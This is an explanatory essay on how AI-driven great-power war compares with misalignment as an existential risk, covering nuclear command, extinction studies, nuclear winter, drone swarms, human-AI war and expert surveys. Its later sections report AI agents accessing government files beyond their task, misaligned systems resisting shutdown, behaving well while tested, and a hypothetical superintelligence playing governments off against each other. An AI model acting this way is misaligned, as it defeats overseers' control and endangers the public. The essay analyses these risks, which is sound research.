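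AI analysts might also help leaders understand how they look to the other side. In one of Payne's games, Claude noted that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it described the situation as an extremely dangerous spiral but then escalated sharply, on the grounds that backing down would make it look weak. Claude identified the danger in both games, and a human leader with the same analysis would still have to choose whether to back down or escalate.

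Fearon suggests that AI could also discourage war if it makes both sides very good at hacking. Neither side could then be sure that its own weapons and communications would work, which would make starting a complicated military operation riskier. He thinks this could be a mild force for peace if the two sides are about equally capable. But if only one side can remove all the intruders from its networks, it may become more confident about attacking.

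### Promises and rules

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

These statements help by discouraging a new Dead Hand, but they cover only the final decision. An AI system could identify an incoming attack, recommend a response and prepare the orders, and a president with a few minutes to approve them would still formally be in control. Human control means more if the president has time to question the warning and can get advice from people who did not rely on the same system.

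Rules on autonomous weapons are less advanced. On 21 November 2026, United Nations talks on weapons that operate with little or no human oversight ended with a pledge to hold further talks, aimed at developing new rules within two years. According to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. One diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the outcome disappointing but said it could have been much worse. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the countries had made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons.

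Armed forces are developing autonomous weapons before rules for them are in place. The Pentagon plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will probably prompt other militaries to develop such weapons faster.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might do little about the nuclear dangers. It could restrict a drone that chooses whom to kill but allow an unarmed one that follows a submarine. It would probably not cover software that analyses radar data or advises a general. Such software is also much harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors can count launchers, but a military could change its warning software overnight, and outsiders would not know how much its officers relied on it.

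## Could an AI-driven war end humanity or its future?

A nuclear war over AI could be the worst disaster in history without being an existential catastrophe, because humanity is hard to wipe out and most wars don't end in permanent rule by the victor. People who write about AI and war often don't explain how such a disaster would become existential.

### How hard is it to kill everyone?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND asked whether an AI that tried to exterminate humanity could succeed. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear weapons, engineered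 pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet as methods of extermination.

Vermeer summarised the results in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Even if an AI launched all of the roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons in existence, they would probably not kill everyone. Burning the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

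Pathogens are more dangerous. One that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, so to cause extinction the AI would also have to find and kill them. The team could not rule out that an AI could do this.

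Heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. But the team found it unclear how AI would help anyone do this, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens*, which quotes the report at length.

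For any of these methods to work, the AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary machinery, get help from people without revealing its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed. A government at war already has factories, laboratories and people who follow secret orders. But it wants its own side to survive, so it has no reason to hunt down people in the last isolated villages. The report concludes that extinction by these methods is not plausible unless someone seeks it. If that is right, a war between states would be very unlikely to cause extinction directly.

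### The surrender of the Netherlands

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, disputed the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The group sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and thinks people cannot predict the plans of something much smarter than them. One reader replied that the critics should at least describe another method.

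The Observatory also objects that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that gained control of humanity this way could exterminate it later, by any method and over any length of time. Another reader answered that RAND had deliberately studied only methods of extinction.

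The Rotterdam figure leaves out the people who died in the previous days of fighting, and the German army was already deep inside the country. Still, a conqueror, whether human or AI, has to kill far fewer people to control a population than to exterminate it. RAND's results therefore offer little reassurance about a war that ends in world domination.

### Soot, crops and trade

Famine would probably be the greatest threat to people far from the fighting. Burning cities produce soot. Rain and settling remove it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can block sunlight for years. The resulting cold and drought, known as nuclear winter, would ruin harvests around the world.

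*Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) estimates that more than 2 billion people could die of famine after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Its scenarios range from 5 million to 150 million tonnes of soot. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites earlier estimates of tens to hundreds of millions of direct deaths. It also finds that damage to the ozone layer could cause more than 75,000 deaths from skin cancer, far fewer than from famine.

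These estimates depend on a long chain of assumptions, starting with how many weapons the two sides would use. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, notes that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of warheads, far more than exist today. Its own largest scenario has 2,000. It also says a country is more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it.

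Scientists disagree most about the soot. Nobody knows exactly how much of a modern city would burn, whether separate fires would merge into a firestorm strong enough to lift soot into the stratosphere, or how much of the soot rain would wash out as it rose. University researchers tend to expect severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their scientists' judgement, but accepts that some of their criticism is fair. A United Nations panel expects to publish a study in 2027.

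The forum post *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter* combines results from both sides. It estimates that 20% of large nuclear wars would cool the land by at least 1°C, and 1% by at least 4°C. One commenter objects that the model assumes firestorms are unlikely, which is the point in dispute.

The effects on food are uncertain too. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, 2025) cites scenarios in which the world loses up to about 90% of its staple crops in the worst year, but scientists have studied gradual warming much more than sudden cooling. The death toll would also depend on whether countries kept trading and gave people the grain they now feed to animals. Xia and colleagues calculate how much food each nation would have after using up its stocks, so a country might do better than they estimate if it could still import food, or worse if it lost its fuel and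 fertiliser.

This dispute matters much more for how many people would die than for whether humanity would survive. If 5.3 billion people starved, the top of the range from Xia and colleagues, and explosions killed several hundred million more, over 2 billion people would still be alive. The National Academies did not assess radioactive fallout, which would kill more people. Even so, the direct effects of a nuclear war with today's arsenals seem very unlikely to cause extinction.

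### Could the survivors rebuild?

A population can recover from very small numbers if it has enough time. If 800,000 survivors increased by 1% a year, the population would return to 8 billion in a little over 900 years. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to pre-industrial growth rates, it would take about 9,200 years.

The survivors would probably have that long. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the risk of extinction from natural causes is less than 1 in 870,000 per year. At that rate, the risk over 9,200 years is at most about 1%. The RAND team warns, however, that a much smaller population could face a high risk of extinction from the next catastrophe. The risk may depend on where the survivors live, since a single eruption or epidemic could kill a population confined to one island but not one spread over several continents.

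Food production might also recover sooner than the famine estimates suggest. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers how the United States could feed itself if it couldn't grow crops outdoors, catch fish or import anything. The author thinks even a nuclear winter is unlikely to be that bad. Large food stocks would give the country time to scale up other ways of making food, and its varied industries could supply much of the equipment.

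But that plan needs working factories, and a nuclear war would destroy many of them in the countries best able to carry it out. García Martínez treats the worldwide loss of electricity or industry as a separate danger to the food supply. A country hit by both cold and power cuts might have to farm by hand just as its harvests failed.

Rebuilding civilisation is harder to predict than regrowing a population. Survivors would have books, tools, domesticated plants and huge amounts of scrap metal, none of which the first farmers had. But people have already used up much of the easily reached coal and oil, so a second industrial revolution might be slower. If the war spared Australia or much of South America, some industrial societies might never collapse. Permanent collapse therefore seems unlikely, but there has never been a global collapse to learn from.

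### Weapons that AI might add

This assumes weapons roughly like today's. AI could speed up research into new ones, and biological weapons are the clearest concern. *Extinction of the human species* describes a "stealth" pathogen that causes no symptoms at first and infects most of humanity before anyone notices. Many communities would then isolate too late, and isolation is the main obstacle to extinction in RAND's pathogen scenario.

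The same review describes mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on creating them. They feared the bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and spread almost unchecked.

A government has an obvious reason not to release a pathogen that would kill its own people, but it might do so if it wrongly believed it had a vaccine. It might also build such a weapon only as a threat, then lose control of it when an enemy bombed the laboratory. A commenter on the forum post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* agrees that nuclear war poses little direct extinction risk, but worries that it could lead to the release of biological weapons while weakening defences against them.

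Such a combination is probably the most plausible way for a war to cause extinction. The RAND report likewise notes that a less lethal pathogen could be enough if nuclear weapons also struck the surviving population centres. But even combined disasters might leave many people alive. If a nuclear war left 2.5 billion survivors and a plague then killed 99.9% of them, 2.5 million people would still be alive.

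AI could also lead countries to build more of the weapons that already exist. RAND's conclusion about nuclear war applies to about 12,000 warheads, but the world had more than 70,000 in the 1980s. If AI and robots made factories much more productive, a new arms race could produce far more than that. Nobody can estimate the danger from weapons that have not been invented, which is a reason to trust the reassuring results less for the more distant future.

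### How many drones would it take?

Swarms of autonomous drones could kill without starting a plague or a nuclear winter. Maas and colleagues examine a calculation by the physicist Anthony Aguirre for "slaughterbots", tiny drones that each carry a small explosive charge. If each drone costs $100, half of them kill one person each, and delivery doubles the cost, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million, or $400 per death.

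Nuclear weapons cost about as much per death as swarms. Maas and colleagues cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. If one warhead killed 100,000 people, that would be $180 to $530 per death, not counting the missile. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms look only somewhat less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction. A state that already has nuclear weapons therefore has little reason to build swarms for mass killing.

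Maas and colleagues also based their argument on the limited supply of drones. But at Aguirre's success rate, killing a million people would take 2 million drones, which Ukraine alone can now make in a year. Maas and colleagues themselves noted that people bought about 5 million consumer drones in 2020 and that civilian factories might make such an attack feasible.

The number of drones is therefore no longer a convincing reason to doubt that swarms could cause a global catastrophe. Their limited range and reliability are better reasons. Small drones' batteries run out quickly, people can shelter indoors, and many of Ukraine's drones need a human pilot or never reach a target. Larger drones could carry bigger explosives or biological agents, but the supply or potency of those weapons would then limit the harm.

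This method falls far short of causing extinction. Killing 8 billion people would take 16 billion drones at the same success rate, more than 1,600 times the 9.6 million consumer drones that people will buy in 2030, according to one forecast. The attacker would also have to deliver them to every inhabited place on Earth while people fought back.

### A victor nobody could overthrow

Policing the world would take far fewer drones than killing everyone in it. One for every thousand people would be about 8 million, fewer than the forecast for consumer drone sales. A victor with such a force, and AI to watch for dissent, might control conquered countries without a large army of its own.

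The German occupation of the Netherlands lasted five years and ended because foreign armies defeated Germany. A regime that had conquered the whole world would face no foreign armies. It would still have to survive rebellions, quarrels among its leaders and the death of its founder, all of which have brought down empires. AI could help it survive all three if the AI obeyed the regime reliably, replaced soldiers who might change sides and kept enforcing the founder's wishes after the founder died.

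But if Fearon is right that even a superintelligence could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attempt at world conquest would end in retaliation or a stalemate. A government whose own cities had been destroyed would also struggle to rule other countries. Lock-in through war is therefore mainly a danger if AI gives one side a decisive strategic advantage. In that case there might be little fighting, because other countries could surrender as the Dutch did.

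A victor might also choose not to rule forever. After the Second World War, the United States was the only nuclear power and had troops in Germany and Japan. It helped both countries rebuild, and by 1952 West Germany had an elected government and Japan had regained its independence. A different government with the same advantage might have behaved differently, so the risk of lock-in depends on who wins as well as the technology.

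### A damaged world that still builds AI

A war could also do permanent harm indirectly. The commenter on nuclear war's tail risk fears that destroying the current nuclear powers would disrupt international cooperation and endanger features of liberal democracy that arose partly by luck. If industrial civilisation survived, people might develop superintelligence under harsher governments that trusted each other less.

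A war could also reduce the later risk from AI. If it destroyed chip factories, it might delay advanced AI by years, and survivors who blamed AI for the war might insist on strict limits. Governments founded the United Nations in 1945 partly in response to World War II.

But shared suffering did not lead to agreement on the most dangerous technology of the time. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union, which had lost more than 20 million people in the war, rejected the plan because it did not trust the Americans to give up their own bombs. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949.

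## How do these pathways compare with direct misalignment, and how do they feed each other?

Governments at war usually want their own people to survive, which limits the harm they will do and leaves someone to rebuild. A misaligned AI system might have no interest in whether people survive. Many researchers therefore consider direct misalignment the greater danger. War and misalignment can also cause each other.

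### Why an AI system might turn on people

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, not by writing goals into them directly. Rendall and colleagues explain that this controls what a system does in training but leaves its reasons largely unknown. A system that earns high ratings for helping customers may have learned to help them, or to do whatever earns high ratings. The difference might appear only after release, when the system finds a way to get the ratings without helping. Testing may miss the problem, because leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently.

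More money, computing power and time would help with almost any goal, and a system can't achieve much after people switch it off. A capable system with the wrong goals would therefore have reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, even if it bore people no ill will. Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants whose anthill lies in the way of a hydroelectric project. People might be unable to stop a far more capable system from using the land and energy that people need to live.

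Each step of the argument could fail. Training may produce goals close enough to what developers intended, or developers may catch a dangerous system while they can still switch it off. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found little basis for high confidence either that the existential risk is large or that there is none. AI systems have since knowingly broken rules to earn rewards, which supports the first step more than the last.

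### Severity, warning and recovery

The table compares a misaligned takeover with the other two main pathways:

| | Direct misalignment | Great-power war over AI | Slow loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Up to billions of deaths, but probably not extinction | Permanent loss of control, perhaps in comfort |
| Chance of recovery | Very low after a takeover | Good, unless a victor gains permanent rule or someone uses far deadlier weapons | Good at first, then falling |
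| Warning | Perhaps none | Months of tension, then perhaps minutes | Years or decades, but easy to ignore |
| Who could prevent it | Every developer able to build such a system, or governments that can restrain them all | The leaders of a few states | Many companies, governments and voters acting together |
| Would solving alignment remove it? | Yes, if every such developer used the solution | No, and it might make war more likely | Partly |

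The most important difference is in survivors' chances of recovery. After a nuclear war, they would face cold and hunger, but probably no enemy that could block rebuilding for centuries. A misaligned AI that had taken over would be more capable than the survivors and would expect them to try to regain control.

A misaligned system also has a reason to behave well until nobody can stop it, so people might see no warning, whereas the signs of an approaching war are much harder to hide.

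Misalignment is difficult to prevent because one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. Rendall and colleagues call this a case of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious party decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers could each release a dangerous system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will release it. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though few of the projects could compete with today's leading companies.

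Solving alignment would not prevent a war and could make one more likely. A state would have more to fear from a rival's AI project if it expected the project to succeed, whereas it might wait if it expected the project to fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe: misaligned takeover, misuse of aligned AI, preventive war, accumulated disruption, and gradual takeover by AI systems that each do what their users intend. They argue that these routes rest on substantially different assumptions, so rejecting one is not much reason to reject the others.

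### The three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to build superintelligence faces three dangers: a rival could win, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new, and they consider any analysis that ignores it "drastically incomplete".

The third danger, losing control of AI, changes the reasoning about whether to race because a country cannot escape it by winning. Racing faster reduces the chance that a rival will win, and a government might accept some risk of war in exchange. But racing faster also leaves less time to make AI controllable, and a system that escaped control would threaten everyone, including the winner.

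It also gives each country an interest in its rival's safety. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win, and whichever wins has a 20% chance of losing control. If one finds a perfect safety method that doesn't slow it down, but keeps the method to itself, the overall risk falls only to 10%. If it shares the method and its rival uses it, the risk falls to zero. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

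The comparison with bomb locks may be too encouraging. A lock makes a bomb safer without making it more destructive, but a method for controlling AI would also make a rival's AI more useful in war. A government that feared defeat more than loss of control might therefore keep the method secret. Rendall and colleagues still think that cooperation on safety research could succeed where more ambitious agreements fail. Success seems most likely for methods that detect dangerous behaviour without making a system more capable.

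Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a preventive war but also less likely to prepare for a system that escapes control. Convincing them only that superintelligence would be powerful could encourage them to race or attack. If they also believed that its builder might lose control of it, they would have a reason to hold back.

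A government that was certain a rival's AI would escape control would have a reason to attack the project, which could lead to war, even if it completely trusted the rival's intentions. If the rival were the United States, American promises not to dominate other countries would not reassure that government. Evidence that the Americans could control their system might, but the same evidence would alarm a government that feared American power.

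### How rivalry makes loss of control more likely

A race takes time, staff and money away from safety research. Rendall and colleagues add that it encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and that it hinders joint research between the United States and China. They quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who fear that officials could tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

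War would increase the pressure to keep using an AI system that behaves strangely. A company in peacetime can withdraw such a system, but a country that relies on one to coordinate its air defences cannot easily switch it off during a bombardment. Commanders would also have reasons to give AI systems access to weapons and communications, and to train them to deceive an enemy.

On the other hand, armies need weapons that follow orders, so a war could increase spending on controlling AI. This would help most with failures commanders can see, such as a drone attacking the wrong target. It would help less with a system that obeyed every order while waiting for a chance to take over.

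Rendall and colleagues warn that aligned AI systems may not stay aligned if they have to compete with powerful misaligned ones. They also suggest that states that do not pursue power may lose influence to states that do, so the most powerful AI systems are likely to serve governments that want to expand their influence. Competition would then favour dangerous aims even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

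### What a misaligned system could do with a rivalry

A misaligned system could also exploit rivalry between states. Rendall and colleagues quote a scenario from Lukas Gloor, a researcher on long-term risks, in which a superintelligence sends copies of its code to foreign governments, along with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. Gloor thinks the best targets would be governments with little to lose.

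A government that expected to be conquered might accept such an offer even if it suspected a trap. If two rivals both came to depend on copies of the system, neither could shut down its own copy without exposing itself to the other. The system would then be safe from both, even though they might be able to stop it by acting together.

A misaligned system could also forge evidence of an attack to start a war. It is less clear that this would serve its goals, since a nuclear war would destroy the power stations, chip factories and data centres it depended on. Until it could maintain these without people, it would probably gain more by playing governments off against each other. A less capable system could do more damage by mistake, because it might not foresee how a government would respond.

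### An intrusion in Australia and a ship in the Middle East

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, gained access to non-public files connected to a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026), OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told Australian officials on 10 September, and it became public later that month. The company said its models had been trying to answer questions about Australia during an internal evaluation. It found no evidence that they had accessed patient records.

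OpenAI later disclosed that a model had also obtained unpublished fire statistics from an agency in New South Wales. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the intrusion a new kind of cyber incident.

In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* (2026), Cory Alpert, who worked in the Biden White House, argues that if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese company, Australia would have assumed that a hostile government had ordered the attack. He dates the intrusion to 18 June, so Australian officials heard about it from OpenAI 12 weeks later.

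Neither Alpert nor ABC News reports that Australia ever suspected a foreign state. The agent came from an ally's company and took low-value information, and the government had time to investigate. The incident shows that an AI system can break into a government's computers without anyone ordering it to, but not that such an intrusion is likely to start a war. The danger would be much greater if a Chinese agency found an American AI agent in its networks during a crisis over Taiwan, especially if those networks also served China's missile forces.

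An honest explanation might not help much in such a crisis. If AI systems sometimes attack on their own, a government that ordered an attack could falsely blame its AI, so the victim might reject a true account as an excuse. OpenAI could show investigators its records, but a military that did the same might reveal how its systems work.

An incident earlier in 2026 came closer to a clash between great powers, although no AI system had broken into anything. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the CNN story, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*,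 armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air. The military then discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". The account relies on unnamed sources, and China might have answered a boarding with a protest instead of force. Still, the false report got as far as preparations for an operation before anyone caught the error. The chatbot could cause this by giving a wrong answer that people believed, without hidden goals or a plan to gain power.

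### Could people and AI systems go to war?

The wars discussed so far are between states. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks whether people and AI systems could fight each other for the same reasons that states do. He considers AI with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. War would harm both sides, so they should prefer a deal, but he gives three reasons why they might fail to reach one.

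First, people and AI systems may disagree about who would win a war. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. If people are certain they would win, they will demand at least 80, leaving the AI systems at most 20. The AI systems will then prefer war if they think they have more than a 25% chance of winning.

Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely because tests measure AI abilities poorly and nobody has fought this kind of war. People may also be overconfident, since many doubt that AI could be anything but docile.

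The second reason is that AI systems will probably grow stronger, so people would expect any deal they made today to become worse for them later. A declining state that considers a preventive war has the same expectation. Some deals would also shift power. For example, AI systems that accepted an off switch would have to rely on people not to use it, while people who let the systems improve themselves would have to rely on the systems not to use their new strength.

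The last reason is that a war between people and AI systems might have few natural limits. States often spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, biological weapons would not harm them, and the data centres they run on may be in the middle of human cities. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

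His remedies include measuring AI abilities better and limiting how fast they grow. He also suggests trading with AI systems, giving them property rights, and perhaps setting aside a territory for them, such as Antarctica. People and AI systems would then both have something to lose from war, and they could fight over a border instead of fighting everywhere. But land and property would also make the systems more powerful, which could cause the shift in power he wants to avoid.

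One objection is that AI systems would compromise to avoid the losses of war. A participant in a forum discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* says this view makes sense if, as many social scientists think, war is usually worse than compromise. Goldstein starts from the same point, so the disagreement is over how often bargaining fails. Uncertainty could make both sides cautious instead of overconfident. If each side in the example thought it had only a 30% chance of winning, war would be worth 24 to each, leaving plenty of room for a deal.

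Another objection is that AI systems might never unite as one side in a conflict, because systems built by different companies could have different goals and might help people against other AI systems. Goldstein replies that they could organise through online votes, shared funds and strikes, or fight without a government, as guerrillas do in civil wars. He also recommends building AI systems with varied designs to make it harder for them to act together.

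The argument's most serious limit, which Goldstein acknowledges, is that it does not apply to AI far stronger than humanity, because such an AI would not need to bargain with people. The fast growth that makes war likely in his account would also shorten the period in which the two sides were evenly matched, though that period could still be dangerous. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers have neglected the possibility that an AGI would see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. People who feared that the AI would soon become unstoppable would also have a reason to strike first, even if both sides preferred to cooperate.

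### Would obedient systems fight each other?

Suppose researchers solve alignment, and American and Chinese AI systems each do exactly what their governments want. The governments could still disagree about Taiwan, and if they chose to fight, their systems would carry out the war. Goldstein's last problem would mostly disappear, because the people behind each system would have cities and civilians to protect. Disagreement about who would win and fear of a growing rival would remain.

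Obedient AI might help with both. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help governments monitor arms control agreements, avoid misjudgements and make binding commitments. For example, two governments could give a jointly inspected AI system control of a shared fund and instruct it to pay compensation automatically if either broke an agreement. They could also let a trusted system examine both armies' secrets and report only which would probably win. Either arrangement would work only if both sides trusted the system, and Davidson worries that states may refuse to let rivals inspect their AI.

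Binding commitments can also cause wars. Suppose the American and Chinese governments are dividing something worth 100, and each irrevocably orders its AI to fight unless it gets at least 60. If only one had done this, the other would have done better to accept 40 than to fight a ruinous war. Because both have, their demands total 120 and war follows, even though each AI understood and obeyed its instructions. The governments could avoid this by ordering their systems to check for a conflicting commitment first, but each might hope to gain by committing before the other could respond.

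Aligned systems would therefore make peace easier for governments that wanted it, but would also give more dangerous tools to governments that wanted to threaten each other. The systems might help by advising caution, but leaders could ignore that advice.

### The case for putting misalignment first

Some researchers accept all these links but still think misalignment matters far more than war, because only misalignment makes extinction the likely result. The title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states an extreme version of this view. RAND's study of extinction supports part of the reasoning. It found that killing everyone would probably require a deliberate and lasting effort, which states at war have no reason to make. A misaligned superintelligence might have a reason, or might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. It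 could also keep working after civilisation had collapsed.

War would have to be much more likely than a misaligned takeover to pose the same risk of directly causing an existential catastrophe. Suppose half of all misaligned takeovers would end in extinction or permanent loss of control, but only one in fifty great-power wars would. Wars would then have to be 25 times as likely as takeovers to pose the same risk. The estimate of one half could even be too low, since people would have little chance of reversing a takeover.

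But the severity of a successful takeover is not evidence of how likely it is. Someone who expects developers to keep AI under control could reasonably worry more about war, which has happened many times. A permanent world dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe, and it could happen without any AI system disobeying.

Ranking the pathways by final cause also leaves out how much rivalry adds to the risk from misalignment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misalignment has a 6% chance of ending humanity's future and war has a 1% chance of doing so directly. If a third of the misalignment risk comes from haste caused by rivalry, ending the rivalry would cut that risk by two percentage points, twice the direct risk from war.

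How much ending the race would reduce the danger depends on whether more time would make AI safe. If careful developers could solve alignment with a few more years, ending the race might prevent most of the danger. If, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, nobody could build superintelligence safely with anything like current methods, a slower, more cooperative project would still end in catastrophe unless the developers also agreed to stop.

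## How much weight do risk estimates give to war and failed coordination?

AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so nobody can work out the chance of one from past cases. The available estimates are judgements, mostly from surveys of AI researchers and forecasters. Many surveys cover how likely a catastrophe is, but very few cover how it would happen, and the most direct of those is six years old.

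### Five scenarios and "other"

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios and of any other scenario. The second and third scenarios below come from an essay by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

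| Scenario | What happens | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Influence-seeking AI | Training accidentally teaches many AI systems to seek influence, and they eventually take it from people | 16% |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue simple targets instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence | 18% |
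| War | AI makes a war between people worse, and the war causes the catastrophe | 15–18% |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war | 15–18% |
| Other | Anything else | 25% |

The survey defined war as "some kind of war between humans, exacerbated by developments in AI", that causes an existential catastrophe. The catastrophe had to be one that would not have happened without AI, and its immediate cause had to be "the deliberate actions of humans", such as using nuclear or AI-enabled weapons. The definition would include a president launching missiles because of a false AI warning, but not an automated system launching them by itself or a war that would have been just as bad without AI.

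No scenario specifically covered failed coordination. If a race led a developer to release a misaligned system that took over, that outcome belonged under one of the first two scenarios. The third scenario is the closest to a slow loss of control, but it describes what the AI systems do without specifying whether competition made people use them.

The survey also defined a catastrophe "due to AI" very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. Read literally, that includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an obedient AGI would have prevented if anyone had built one. The organisers confirmed that they meant to include such cases but admitted that the survey did not make this clear, and at least one respondent remembered being unsure. This makes the figure for war harder to interpret than the others.

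### Why the averages do not add up

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Even if all five named scenarios had medians of 12.5%, the six medians would add up to only 82.5%.

This often happens with medians, because they don't depend on how far the extreme answers are from the middle. Suppose five researchers give war probabilities of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 70%. The median is 10%, but the 70% answer raises the mean to 20%. In the real survey, every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it a probability of 70% or more. Adding medians can therefore be misleading. The medians for the three misalignment scenarios add up to at most 37.5%, yet the median respondent gave those scenarios 50% in total.

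These means do not add up to 100%, as they should if each person's answers do. A later breakdown, based on a draft of the full results, gave war and misuse 26% together, which is exactly what remains after subtracting 49% for the three misalignment scenarios and 25% for "other". But the survey's own summary puts the mean for each named scenario between 15% and 18%, so war and misuse should total at least 30%.

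The means in the table add up to at least 105%, which is more than rounding can explain. Some respondents may have skipped questions or given answers that added up to more than 100%, perhaps because the scenarios overlap. Scaling the means to total 100% gives war and misuse about 29–32% together, and war alone about 14–17%. The reported 26% is therefore probably somewhat low.

Respondents also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. Almost two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios, but they did not all pick the same three. The middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20% for the superintelligence scenario, and covered a range of 31 percentage points for at least one other option. Respondents were also unsure of their answers. On a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die), the median respondent chose 2.

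Since then, ChatGPT has appeared, the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China, and AI has spread through several armed forces, any of which could have changed the answers. Opinions were already changing in 2020, when 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Specialists in war might also have answered the questions about war differently from the AI specialists surveyed.

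### From a share to a probability

War's share of about 15% is a conditional probability. It is the chance that war was the cause, given that AI has already caused an existential catastrophe. The total probability also depends on how likely such a catastrophe is:

probability of an existential war due to AI = probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI × war's share

People disagree widely about the overall chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who held opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If both groups attributed 15% of that risk to war, the risk from war would be 3% for the concerned group and about 1 in 5,600 for the sceptics. Raising war's share from 10% to 20% only doubles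 the result, whereas replacing the sceptics' overall estimate with the concerned group's multiplies it by more than 160.

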